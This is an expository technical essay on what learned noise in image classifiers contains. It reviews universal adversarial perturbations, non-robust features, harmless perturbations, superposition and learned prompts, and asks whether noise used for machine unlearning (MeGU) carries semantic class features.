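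Updating the positive noise at every step looks like the riskiest policy, though with a shared backward pass it would add almost no computation. The weights and the noise would then both lower the loss for the perturbing label, as in Huang and colleagues' min-min objective, and the noise could become a shortcut. Panda and Roy's templates avoid this because all classes share them, but MeGU makes its positive noise for one label at a time. Ascent on the negative noise is less risky because it pushes against the old label without directly favouring the new one.

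Refreshing stored noise between epochs is practical if only selected batches are updated. Forgetting one CIFAR-100 class uses 500 forget images and 10,000 retained ones, so each epoch takes 10,500 training passes. Making a batch of 256 noise arrays from scratch with UNSIR's 40 steps takes 10,240 passes, nearly as many as an epoch. With ten perturbing labels and one forgotten class, replacing every batch would take more passes than ten epochs of training. Running five further steps on only the stored negative batch would take 1,280 passes, about an eighth of an epoch.

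For a run this short, the evidence favours keeping the positive noise and checking the negative noise after each epoch. The check needs only a forward pass on the stored arrays, to see whether the probability of the forgotten class is still as low as at the start. That probability will also fall as the network forgets the class, so the same pass on plain random arrays is needed for comparison. If the stored arrays no longer lower the probability more than random ones do, a few more ascent steps could restore the difference, or the negative noise could be dropped.

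## One pattern for all images: universal perturbations and their dominant class

A universal perturbation is a single noise pattern that changes a frozen network's prediction on most images. Forget vectors are a special case, limited to the images the network should forget. Because the same pattern has to work on very different photographs, its effect can't depend on the details of any one of them. This makes universal perturbations useful for studying what learned noise contains.

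### Building the pattern from small pushes

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, start with a pattern v of zeros and go through a set of photographs one at a time:

1. If adding v already changes the network's answer, the procedure moves on to the next photograph.
2. Otherwise it finds the shortest extra push that takes the photograph plus v across a class boundary, and adds that push to v.
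3. If v is now larger than a fixed limit, the procedure moves it back to the nearest allowed pattern.

The passes continue until v changes the network's prediction on a chosen share of the photographs. The method needs no labels because it uses the network's own predictions. Like negative noise, v is optimised without a target class.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made each pattern using 10,000 ImageNet photographs and let no pixel value change by more than 10 on the scale from 0 to 255. They tested each pattern by adding it to 50,000 new photographs. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed, first in the network that the pattern was made for and then in five other networks.

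| Network the pattern was made for | Same network | Other networks, lowest | Other networks, highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7 | 42.1 | 71.8 |
| CaffeNet | 93.3 | 39.9 | 74.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0 | 45.5 | 50.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9 | 39.2 | 46.2 |
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 55.8 | 73.1 |
| VGG-19 | 77.8 | 53.6 | 73.5 |

Transfer rates are highest between closely related networks, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. Making a pattern takes few photographs. One made for GoogLeNet from only 500, half the number of ImageNet classes, changed more than 30% of the network's answers on new photographs.

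Random noise is far less effective. With its length limited to 2,000 (the average photograph has a length of about 50,000), the universal pattern changed 85% of CaffeNet's answers, while a random pattern of the same length changed 10%. To find out why, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues examined the shortest pushes that take individual photographs across a boundary. These pushes lie mostly in a small subspace of all possible directions. A random pattern from the subspace's first 100 dimensions changed nearly 38% of the answers. The boundaries around unrelated photographs therefore face in similar directions, so one pattern can push many photographs across them.

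A universal pattern is still some 40 times longer than the shortest perturbation that fools the network on a single photograph. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that a random pattern would need a length of about 20,000, which is that shortest length times the square root of the number of pixel values. With about 150,000 pixel values, the shortest length works out to about 50, compared with about 2,000 for the universal pattern.

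### A few labels take over

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each class to the label that most of its images received once the pattern was added. For GoogLeNet, the arrows formed separate clusters, and most arrows in each cluster pointed to a single label. The researchers call these labels dominant and suggest that they occupy large regions of the image space.

A linear classifier would show the same effect for a simpler reason. Adding a pattern shifts its logits by the same amounts for every image, so a pattern with a large enough norm moves every image to the class whose logit gains most. The ascent in the three-class example drifted to class 3 in a similar way. This explanation doesn't require the dominant classes to have unusually large regions, but it can't be the whole explanation for GoogLeNet, which has several dominant labels.

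If the negative noise in MeGU favours a dominant label, it may push the image towards a class other than the perturbing label and work against the positive noise. Wang and colleagues don't report which labels the network gives to their negative noise. They could find out by running the stored arrays through the frozen network and counting how often it predicts each label.

### Photograph or pattern: which one shapes the output?

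Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, run the network three times, on a photograph a, on a perturbation b and on their sum c. Each run gives a list of 1,000 logits, written L_a, L_b and L_c. They compare the lists with the Pearson correlation

r(L_a, L_c) = cov(L_a, L_c) / (σ_a σ_c)

where cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation of a list. The correlation is 1 if the two lists rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they have no linear relation. Whichever input correlates more strongly with the sum counts as dominant.

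They first tried this on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs with the network VGG19. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the photographs, and that photograph had the higher correlation 96% of the time. In the other 555, the network gave the sum a third label, which the measure can't predict.

The table, from *Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images* (2020), shows the test on a photograph of a lorikeet, a kind of parrot.

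| Added to the lorikeet | Network's answer | Correlation of the sum with the photograph | Correlation of the sum with the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a macaque | Lorikeet | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Gaussian noise | Lorikeet | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| Universal pattern, no target | Yorkshire terrier | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Universal pattern, target "sea lion" | Sea lion | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| Noise for this image, no target | Macaw | 0.95 | −0.01 |
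| Noise for this image, target "sea lion" | Sea lion | 0.62 | 0.25 |

With a universal pattern, the photograph influences the logits about as little as Gaussian noise does in the second row. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the pattern contains the features and the photograph behaves like noise. Targeted patterns gave similar results with two more photographs on other networks, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.89 for the pattern and −0.12 and 0.10 for the photograph.

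The pattern must be setting most of the logits, because the sea lion logit, which training pushes up, could not produce such a high correlation alone. If the other 999 logits were unrelated between the two lists, the sea lion logit would have to stand about 138 standard deviations above them in both lists to produce a correlation of 0.95.

The pattern probably also suppresses the network's response to the lorikeet in the photograph. If the network simply added the pattern's logits to the photograph's, and the two were uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with the combined logits would sum to 1. A correlation of 0.95 with the pattern would then leave 0.31 for the photograph, but the measured value is 0.06.

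Some photographs resist. A pineapple remained a pineapple under the targeted pattern, and there the photograph had the higher correlation, 0.85 against 0.28.

### What the correlation leaves open

The answer depends only on the largest logit, so it can change even when the correlation across all the logits is high. In the fifth row of the table, the logits of the sum correlate at 0.95 with those of the photograph, yet the answer changes from one parrot to another. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that noise made for a single image breaks their assumption that the two inputs are independent.

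A more basic limit is that "feature" here means whatever reliably controls the logits, so a quirk of one network would pass the test as easily as a whisker or a flipper. Testing the patterns on other networks is a better way to distinguish the two, because other networks should also classify a recognisable sea lion as one. Zhang and colleagues' targeted patterns made the network they were designed for classify 50% to 83% of photographs as "sea lion". The VGG19 pattern did the same for 44.53% of photographs in VGG16, and the VGG16 pattern for 13.69% in VGG19. For every other pair of networks, the rate was at most 1.63%. Zhang and colleagues see faint shapes like sea lions in the patterns, but most of what made the patterns effective was specific to one network or closely related networks.

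The claim that images behave like noise also needs qualifying. It led Zhang and colleagues to train targeted patterns on photographs from unrelated datasets. For VGG16, patterns trained on COCO had an average success rate of 75.1% over eight target classes, compared with 75.0% for patterns trained on ImageNet. But when they trained a pattern on Gaussian noise, its success rate on real photographs was 0.0%, and the network labelled the pattern by itself "zebra". The choice of photographs also matters when there are few of them. Ten ImageNet photographs gave a success rate of 66.01%, while ten photographs of places gave 0.72%.

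They also trained a pattern on plain white images, which is the closest of their experiments to how UNSIR and MeGU make noise. When this pattern was the only input, VGG19's highest logit was for "sea lion". When it was added to photographs, VGG19 classified 0.1% of them as "sea lion", about the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. MeGU's noise isn't limited to 10 per pixel value, so it could be strong enough to work on photographs anyway, but a high score for the noise alone is not evidence of that.

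### Accumulating gradients until a shape appears

Jalwana and colleagues go further than Zhang and colleagues by claiming that people can recognise the target class in a universal pattern. Their follow-up, *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2021), explains why they choose a target. Without one, they write, a universal pattern maps images to random labels, so there is no reason for it to resemble any object. The labels are not random, because some dominate, but a pattern that pushes images towards several labels at once could still resemble none of the corresponding objects.

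Each step of the basic search uses 32 images. One of them, the seed, stays the same throughout, and the procedure rescales the gradients from the other 31 so that their average counts as much as the seed's gradient. It keeps running averages of the gradients, much as common optimisers do for weights. It then tries a step in each direction and keeps the one that gives the target label a higher probability. None of the images come from the target class, so the pattern never contains a photograph of that class.

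The refinement that follows works on the pattern itself:

1. The convolutional layers process the pattern alone, and averaging their output channels gives a coarse map of where it activates the network.
2. An automatic threshold splits the map into strong and weak regions.
3. After enlargement to the size of the image, the map multiplies the pattern by 5 in strong regions and by 0 in weak ones.
4. The basic search resumes, with another refinement every 50 steps up to step 300.

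Multiplying the strong regions by 5 matters less than setting the rest to zero, because the search scales the pattern back to a length of at most 10. If half of the pattern's squared length lies in the strong regions, refinement and rescaling make those regions about 1.4 times stronger, ignoring clipping. All of the allowed length then goes into a few connected patches, which makes the result look much more like an object on an empty background.

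Refinement determines where the pattern remains, but its shape still comes from the gradients. Jalwana and colleagues show the "nail" pattern emerging during the basic search, before any refinement, and the faint sea lions of Zhang and colleagues appeared without a mask. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) also supports this, finding that targeted universal patterns act through local regions that make sense to people and keep working when shifted, whereas noise made for one image does neither.

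So the refinement probably clarifies shapes that are already there. It is hard to say how much it adds, because there is no test in which people name the class from patterns with and without it. Jalwana and colleagues also chose the stopping threshold of 0.8 for visual clarity, which is reasonable for making pictures but makes the results weaker evidence. The images they generate without refinement don't show how much it adds either, because they come from adversarially trained classifiers, whose gradients already show recognisable features.

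The method's mask keeps a few connected regions, which is itself an assumption about what objects look like, although the method is described as using no outside assumptions about the pattern. Akhtar and colleagues claim it gives clearer pictures than earlier work that needed an extra loss term. The patterns also depend on the seed image, which supplies half of every gradient, and different seeds give visibly different patterns for the same class. This conflicts with the argument by Jalwana and colleagues that a pattern reveals the network only if it doesn't depend on a particular image.

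### Different patterns, same output

A network's response to a perturbation often doesn't require the recognisable shape we see in it, so that shape is weaker evidence about the network. In *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) study harmless perturbations, which leave a network's output exactly unchanged however large they are.

Suppose the first layer multiplies an input of n numbers by a matrix A. Adding a pattern δ with Aδ = 0 to the input doesn't change the output of that layer or of anything after it. Such patterns form a subspace of dimension n − rank(A). A first layer with 24 filters and a stride of 4 turns the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image into 1,536, so this subspace has at least 1,536 dimensions.

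Every noise pattern then splits into a harmless part and an effective part at right angles to it. Chen and colleagues show that patterns with the same effective part produce the same output, so each learned noise is one of infinitely many equivalent patterns. For example, if the three-class classifier had a third input with zero weights, the third number in its noise could take any value without changing the output.

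On CIFAR-10, at the largest size tested, Gaussian noise changed a ResNet-50's outputs by 5.00 (root mean squared error), while a harmless pattern changed them by less than 10⁻¹⁴. Large harmless patterns can make a photograph hard for people to recognise without affecting the network's accuracy.

This implies that plain gradient steps never alter the harmless part of learned noise, a consequence Chen and colleagues don't discuss. The input gradient has the form Aᵀg, where g is the gradient at the first layer's output, so its product with a harmless pattern δ is (Aδ)·g, which is zero. If the noise starts from random values, as in UNSIR, their harmless part stays in the final array, and only the size penalty shrinks it. Optimisers that rescale each pixel's step separately can also add new harmless content. Some of what a person sees in a noise array may therefore be unrelated to the class.

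The exact version of this argument doesn't apply to every network. The first layer of a standard ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 has 64 filters and a stride of 1, so it turns 3,072 numbers into 65,536 and normally has no harmless patterns. Later layers can still discard information, but what they discard may depend on the image. For layers without an exact solution, Chen and colleagues compute a least harmful pattern. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, this pattern changed the outputs by only 0.0105 at the largest size, so nearly harmless patterns may be enough for the argument.

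Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found another kind of non-uniqueness. They made five patterns for GoogLeNet from the same photographs, shuffled into a different order each time. The five looked alike, but no two had a normalised inner product above 0.1, so they were almost at right angles. The patterns achieve the same goal but need not produce the same logits.

This may be why training against stored patterns protects so little. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-F for five epochs on images with patterns from a pool of ten, a newly computed pattern changed 76.2% of the answers, down from 93.7%. Repeating the procedure with ten new patterns gave a rate of 80.0%.

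A recognisable nail or sea lion may be meaningful, since the shape may well lie in the effective part of the pattern. But because the pattern isn't unique, a picture alone can't show this. Where the first layer has a harmless subspace, one could remove the pattern's component in that subspace and check whether the shape is still visible.

### Vision transformers and CLIP

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) cites recent evidence that universal perturbations designed for such networks are limited against vision transformers. Researchers have since made patterns specifically for transformers. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) presents a single pattern that disrupts the internal features of several models for medical tissue images, including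 models it wasn't trained on. Random noise of the same size has little effect on those features.

That pattern often shows a grid. The paper traces the grid to the transformer's first step, which cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a list of numbers. The most obvious structure in this noise reflects how the network divides its input, so it would mislead someone looking for tissue features.

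The same first step makes exactly harmless patterns, which don't change the output at all, common in some transformers. ViT-B/32, a widely used version of CLIP, cuts the image into patches of 32 × 32 pixels, and a linear layer reduces each patch's 3,072 colour values to 768. At least three quarters of the input dimensions therefore have no effect on the output, for every image and without any change to the network. Adding harmless patterns to a universal pattern for this model could greatly change its appearance without changing its effect.

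Work with CLIP has also changed the evidence on transfer the most since 2020. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) optimises one pattern against a changing selection of CLIP models, and the pattern transfers to other data, models and tasks. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) uses CLIP and public image datasets to make a universal pattern that causes diverse other models to assign many images to a chosen class. Zhang and colleagues' targeted patterns almost never did this outside the VGG family. Their weak transfer was therefore partly due to how they were made, and networks with different designs do share some responses that a single pattern can trigger. The pattern could trigger these responses through real properties of the target class or through a weakness the networks share.

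## Training on perturbations alone: do the patterns carry real features?

Researchers can test whether learned patterns contain real properties of their target classes by training a new network on images in which only the patterns indicate the correct classes. If the network then recognises ordinary photographs, the patterns must contain information about the classes.

### Photographs with the wrong labels

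In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10:

1. They trained a ResNet-50 on the ordinary photographs and froze it.
2. For each photograph they chose a target class and took 100 descent steps on the loss for that class, keeping the length of the total change to at most 0.5.
3. They gave the altered photograph the target class as its label.
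4. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on clean photographs with their true labels.

A CIFAR-10 photograph has a length of roughly 30 on the same scale, so people hardly notice the change. The training set looks to them like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.

The experiment had two versions. In one, the target class was random, so the visible photograph gave no information about the label. In the other, each class received the label of the next class, so every dog was labelled "frog". The visible photograph then predicted the label perfectly, but a network that relied on it would misclassify clean photographs. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean test photographs. The ImageNet subset has nine groups of animals.

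| Labels in training | Network used to make the patterns | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, clean photographs | None | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Random targets | Ordinary | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Shifted targets | Ordinary | 43.7 | 64.4 |
| Random targets | Adversarially trained | 25.2 | Not reported |
| Shifted targets | Adversarially trained | 5.8 | Not reported |

The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret than the ImageNet ones, because 118 of the 203 classes in the ImageNet subset are dogs. The network reached 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, even though it never had a reliable visible clue to its labels.

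The shifted version is a harder test. A network that learned from the visible photographs would label clean images of dogs "frog" and score close to zero on the true labels. The new network gave the true label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label 16.2%, so it relied more on the faint patterns than on the visible animals. When the patterns came from an adversarially trained network instead, the new network gave the true label 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5%.

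Ilyas and colleagues conclude that ordinary photographs contain patterns that predict the class but that people don't see. They call these patterns non-robust features. Networks use them because training rewards anything predictive. A small perturbation can replace one class's patterns with another's.

The experiment supports the idea that MeGU's positive noise could teach a network something about the new class, although MeGU trains that noise without a photograph.

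### How a faint pattern can outweigh the photograph

A linear classifier shows why the random version can work. Suppose there are two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and the frozen classifier's weights point in the direction ŵ, which has length 1. A perturbation of length ε towards a random target t is then tεŵ. A new linear classifier that starts from zero takes its first training step in the direction of

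average of t(x + tεŵ) = (average of tx) + εŵ

The target is unrelated to the photograph, so the first term shrinks as the number of photographs grows. With 50,000 photographs of length 30, its length is about 30/√50,000, or 0.13, while the length of the second term stays at 0.5. Each photograph is 60 times longer than its pattern, but after averaging, the pattern term is almost four times longer than the photograph term.

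By the same calculation, the experiment would succeed in this linear case even if much of each pattern were useless, which weakens the argument. The new classifier copies ŵ, including any part that reflects a quirk of the old classifier, and it does well on clean photographs because the old classifier did.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, one of several published replies to the paper, raises this objection for deep networks. It treats the result as a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. Ilyas and colleagues answer that the new network can have a different architecture, so it can't simply copy the old weights, and that anything it does copy must be features, as they claimed.

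They also trained five architectures on the shifted images made with the ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's perturbations more often fooled the architectures that learned more from these images. One would expect this if the networks share features, but the plot can't show whether those features are properties of animals or common side effects of training.

### Perturbations that don't teach the target class

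Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that fool one network and almost no others. He trained ten extra ResNet18s from different random starts and minimised

L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

where f is the network to fool, t the target class, y the true class and fᵢ the extra networks. The first term moves f towards the wrong class. The second penalises any change that makes the other networks less sure of the right one.

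He then repeated the shifted-label experiment. "Transfer" in the table is the percentage of perturbations that make a newly trained network predict the target class. The last two columns give results for a network trained on the perturbed images and tested on clean ones.

| Limit on the change | Perturbation | Fools the original | Transfer | True label | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 per pixel value | Ordinary | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
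| 8/255 per pixel value | Nakkiran's | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| Length of 2.5 | Ordinary | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Length of 2.5 | Nakkiran's | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

Nakkiran's perturbations fool the original network almost as reliably as ordinary ones, but a new network learns nothing useful about the target class from them. It learns from the visible content of the photographs instead, so it predicts the shifted labels. A pattern can therefore control a frozen network without containing any feature that predicts the class it produces.

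These patterns may carry some real features, because the second term in the loss can also strengthen features of the true class, which the training set then pairs with the shifted label. The effect is probably small at first, because networks that already recognise the photograph have a loss near zero and contribute almost no gradient. Random targets would make a cleaner test, since the visible photograph would then be no help and useless patterns should lead to about 10% accuracy.

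In their reply to Nakkiran, Ilyas and colleagues accept that both kinds of perturbation exist and say they claimed only that useful non-robust features are part of the cause. They add that his perturbations don't transfer to other networks and that a new network trained on them doesn't learn useful features, which strengthens the link between transfer and useful features. I think they are right about the main claim, but the table also shows how much the size of the effect depends on the recipe. With the pixel limit, even ordinary perturbations led the new network to prefer the shifted label, the opposite of the original result.

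Nakkiran gives a second example, in which the data contain no fragile feature. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when a ResNet18 is trained until it fits 99.9% of 10,000 such images, a change of 0.01 is enough to alter its answer on almost every test image. The network is robust if training stops after one epoch, so the weakness comes from memorising the wrong labels.

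### Other ways of learning

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that a real feature should be useful for more than predicting labels. They compared supervised training with three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise.

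Their main test uses another construction by Ilyas and colleagues. It starts from an unrelated image and alters it until a frozen network's last hidden layer responds as it does to a chosen photograph. The altered image then gets that photograph's label. The altered image still looks like the starting image if the frozen network is an ordinary one, but looks more like the chosen photograph if the network is adversarially trained.

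Li and colleagues trained each method on these images, added a linear probe, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached with natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.307 for images made with an ordinary network and 0.791 for images made with a robust one. The original experiment, with supervised training alone, gives ratios of 0.823 and 0.854, respectively. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one way of learning.

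The comparison is less even than these ratios suggest, because Li and colleagues limited the change to each image to a length of 0.5 with the ordinary network but set no limit with the robust one. The first set therefore consists of natural photographs with faint patterns, and its labels match only the patterns. A method that learns without labels gains little by representing such faint differences, so its features give the probe, which trains on the same images and labels, little information for predicting the labels. The low ratio shows that these methods mostly ignore the patterns, but the patterns may still predict the class.

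In a second, more balanced experiment, Li and colleagues used each of the three label-free methods to make non-robust images from random noise, then trained all four methods on each set. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent.

| Method used to make the images | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.71 | 60.02 | 10.09 | 13.66 |
| Masked | 12.02 | 21.65 | 22.19 | 15.47 |
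| Diffusion | 14.07 | 14.11 | 18.07 | 31.08 |

Each set of patterns works best for the training method that produced it, though the margin is small for masked modelling. Even supervised training, which worked well on faint patterns from a supervised network, gains little from the other sets.

Perturbations also transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between training methods. The difference between methods is one of degree. An attack on the full contrastive objective reduced the accuracy of a classifier built on the contrastive network from 78.51% to 70.31%. A simpler attack, which only pushed the altered image's features away from the original's, reduced it to 33.20%. Transfer between architectures is therefore weaker evidence of a real feature than it seems if all the networks learned in the same way.

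### Why some patterns look like static and others like objects

Noise optimised through an ordinary network usually looks like static, while noise optimised through an adversarially trained network often shows parts of objects. A model with two overlapping classes, which Ilyas and colleagues analyse, shows how this difference can arise even when both networks learn from the same data.

Suppose the class averages are (1, 0.2) and (−1, −0.2), and that within each class the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and the second 0.1. A classifier that uses only the second coordinate is correct on 97.7% of inputs, compared with 84.1% for one that uses only the first. But changing the second coordinate by 0.4 is enough to move it from one class average to the other.

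The best ordinary classifier divides each coordinate's average by its variance, which gives the weights (1, 20). Adversarial training behaves as if every coordinate varied more than it does. The table uses the paper's formula for the adjusted variance, with λ = 4. "Attacked" means an adversary moves each input by 0.3 in the worst direction.

| Training | Weights | Angle to the line between the class averages | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
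|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (1, 20) | 76° | 98.7% | 33% |
| Adversarial | (0.69, 0.66) | 32° | 88.2% | 78% |

Positive noise from the ordinary classifier follows its weights, so it changes almost only the second coordinate, where the inputs hardly vary. Noise from the robust classifier changes both coordinates and is much closer to the visible difference between the classes.

In photographs, fine detail corresponds to the second coordinate. An ordinary network can give a large weight to fine detail that varies little but predicts the class, and its gradient steps then look like static. An adversarially trained network can't rely on such detail, so its gradients contain more edges and shapes. The formal result covers only this simple model and the worst choice of class averages, so it makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it for deep networks.

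Both classifiers in the table separate the same two classes, and their noises differ only because of training, so whether a pattern looks like an object depends on the network as well as the class. A picture of a wolf in the noise would show that the network relies on visible wolf-like shapes, but static could mean either that it relies on a predictive texture or that it has a blind spot.

When Ilyas and colleagues started from random noise and matched the features of an ordinary network, a new network trained on the resulting images reached 45.60% accuracy on clean photographs. When they matched the features of a robust network instead, the figure was 84.10%. They suggest that images built from noise with an ordinary network may be too unlike photographs. UNSIR and MeGU also start from noise and use ordinary networks, so the lower figure is more relevant to them.

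However, training on object-like images doesn't reliably make a network robust. Li and colleagues trained a network normally on images built using a robust one, and the new network classified only 12.37% of photographs correctly under AutoAttack with perturbations limited to 4/255.

### Many small features at once

Another explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. If each feature is a direction in the layer's activations, a layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles. It can store more if the directions overlap slightly and few features are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks became more vulnerable to adversarial examples as they packed in more features per dimension, but it draws only tentative conclusions about how much this explains adversarial examples in practice.

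*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that if many features overlap slightly with a target feature, a perturbation can activate each of them a little. Each contribution is negligible, but together they activate the target. The perturbation looks like noise because it consists mostly of features that are unrelated to the target apart from this overlap.

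The toy network compresses 100 features into 20 units and reconstructs them. Assuming that all 100 feature directions have length 1 and are spread evenly over the 20 dimensions, and ignoring the bias and the final cut-off at zero, the best input perturbation for one output raises it √5 (about 2.24) times as much as an equally long perturbation of that feature alone. Only a fifth of the best perturbation's squared length falls on the feature itself, and the rest is spread over the other 99.

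This calculation, which is not from the paper, suggests how a pattern could look like noise and still teach a network a class. The target feature changes the most, about five times as much as a typical other feature. A new network could therefore learn it from the perturbation, even though changes to unrelated features make up most of the pattern. Gorton and Lewis give a similar explanation for the mislabelled-image result, that perturbations contain combinations of genuinely useful features.

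In their toy networks, more superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped where features share dimensions in opposite pairs. Conversely, adversarial training reduced superposition. Features overlapped about twice as much on average in the non-robust networks they compared as in the robust ones.

The evidence for real networks is indirect, because no one can yet set the amount of superposition in a ResNet. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of learned features. The autoencoders did better on more robust ResNet18s, and Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 autoencoder features on average, compared with 128 for images after a single-step attack and 351 after a multi-step attack.

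These results fit the superposition account, but the first also fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues. If adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, fewer features remain and the activations become easier to rebuild. The jump from 126 to 351 is more specific evidence for superposition, since it suggests that a strong perturbation activates many features at once. Random noise of the same size would be a useful control, because any unusual input might activate extra features.

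*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links vulnerability to superposition, using synthetic models and public datasets. If this account is right, a perturbation towards "wolf" could consist of many real features, most of them associated with things other than wolves, so the choice between features and bugs is too narrow.

### Learned prompts that read like something else

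Language models allow a similar test of whether a learned pattern means what it appears to mean. A model such as GPT-2 first turns each piece of text into an embedding (a list of numbers). Prompt tuning keeps the model frozen and uses gradient descent to optimise a few extra embeddings placed next to the input. These extra embeddings correspond to learned noise, and they don't have to match any real words. People often interpret each one as the word whose embedding matches it best.

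Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested whether this reading can be trusted. They chose a text unrelated to the task and trained a prompt to minimise

(loss on the task) + γ × (squared distance from the embeddings of the chosen text, per word)

with γ = 0.01. They used 62 texts, which included instructions for other tasks and random sentences, and five classification tasks. The table gives average accuracy in per cent with the larger GPT-2 model they call GPT-2 Large. "Overlap" is a score for how closely the words read from the prompt match the chosen text.

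| Task | Free prompt | Prompt held near unrelated text | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two grades | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five grades | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Types of question | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

A learned prompt can make a model grade film reviews even when the words nearest to the prompt form a piece of computer code. Holding the prompt near a true description of the task worked no better on average than holding it near unrelated text. This constraint reduced accuracy less in larger models, by 0.2% in the largest and 1.2% in the smallest.

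This is partly because infinitely many embeddings have the same nearest word, and the model can respond differently to each of them. Its many layers can turn small differences between these embeddings into large differences in the answer.

Khashabi and colleagues started these prompts near unrelated text and penalised movement away from it, so the experiment shows that misleading prompts exist and are easy to make. The nearest words still sometimes hinted at the task. In one prompt for grading film reviews, they were the chosen computer code with "terrible" inserted.

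As with harmless perturbations in images, the appearance of a learned prompt is not enough to establish what the network responds to.

### What a claim of semantic content would have to show

Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) described a lack of consensus, and Gorton and Lewis did the same in 2025. The narrower question of whether the patterns carry real features is more settled. Some perturbations contain information from which a new network can learn a class, while others control one network without containing any such information. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still separates the two kinds. It remains unclear how much of an ordinary perturbation belongs to each kind, and whether superposition explains both.

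None of this shows that a predictive pattern is a semantic feature. Someone who claims that a learned noise contains "fur" should first check whether it works on other networks, including some with different architectures and some that learned without labels. Failure on those networks would suggest that the pattern is a quirk of one network or one way of learning. Success would still leave non-robust features as a possible explanation, since Nakkiran's ordinary perturbations transferred 52% to 82% of the time. A comparison with random noise of the same size would show how much of the effect is just disturbance.

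The noise should also change fur and little else. One could train separate probes for fur, wheels, colour and background on a network's activations, then add the noise to photographs of many classes. The fur score should rise for cats, cars and dinosaurs, while the other scores stay roughly the same. This is probably the hardest test for noise from an ordinary network to pass because, if the superposition account is right, such noise works by activating many unrelated features at once.

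Finally, people should be able to recognise the property. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports an experiment in which, for most of the adversarial images tested, people guessed the computer's label at rates well above chance. But they chose from a list of labels, which is easier than naming what they saw. For learned noise, people should see the pattern without a photograph, alongside patterns for other properties, and without being told its target. Removing the part they recognise should then remove the pattern's effect on the network.

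MeGU's published results address none of these points. Transfer would be the easiest to test first, since Wang and colleagues already made noise for both a ResNet18 and a vision transformer. They could resize the ResNet18's stored noise for "wolf", feed it to the transformer, and count how often the transformer classifies it as "wolf".
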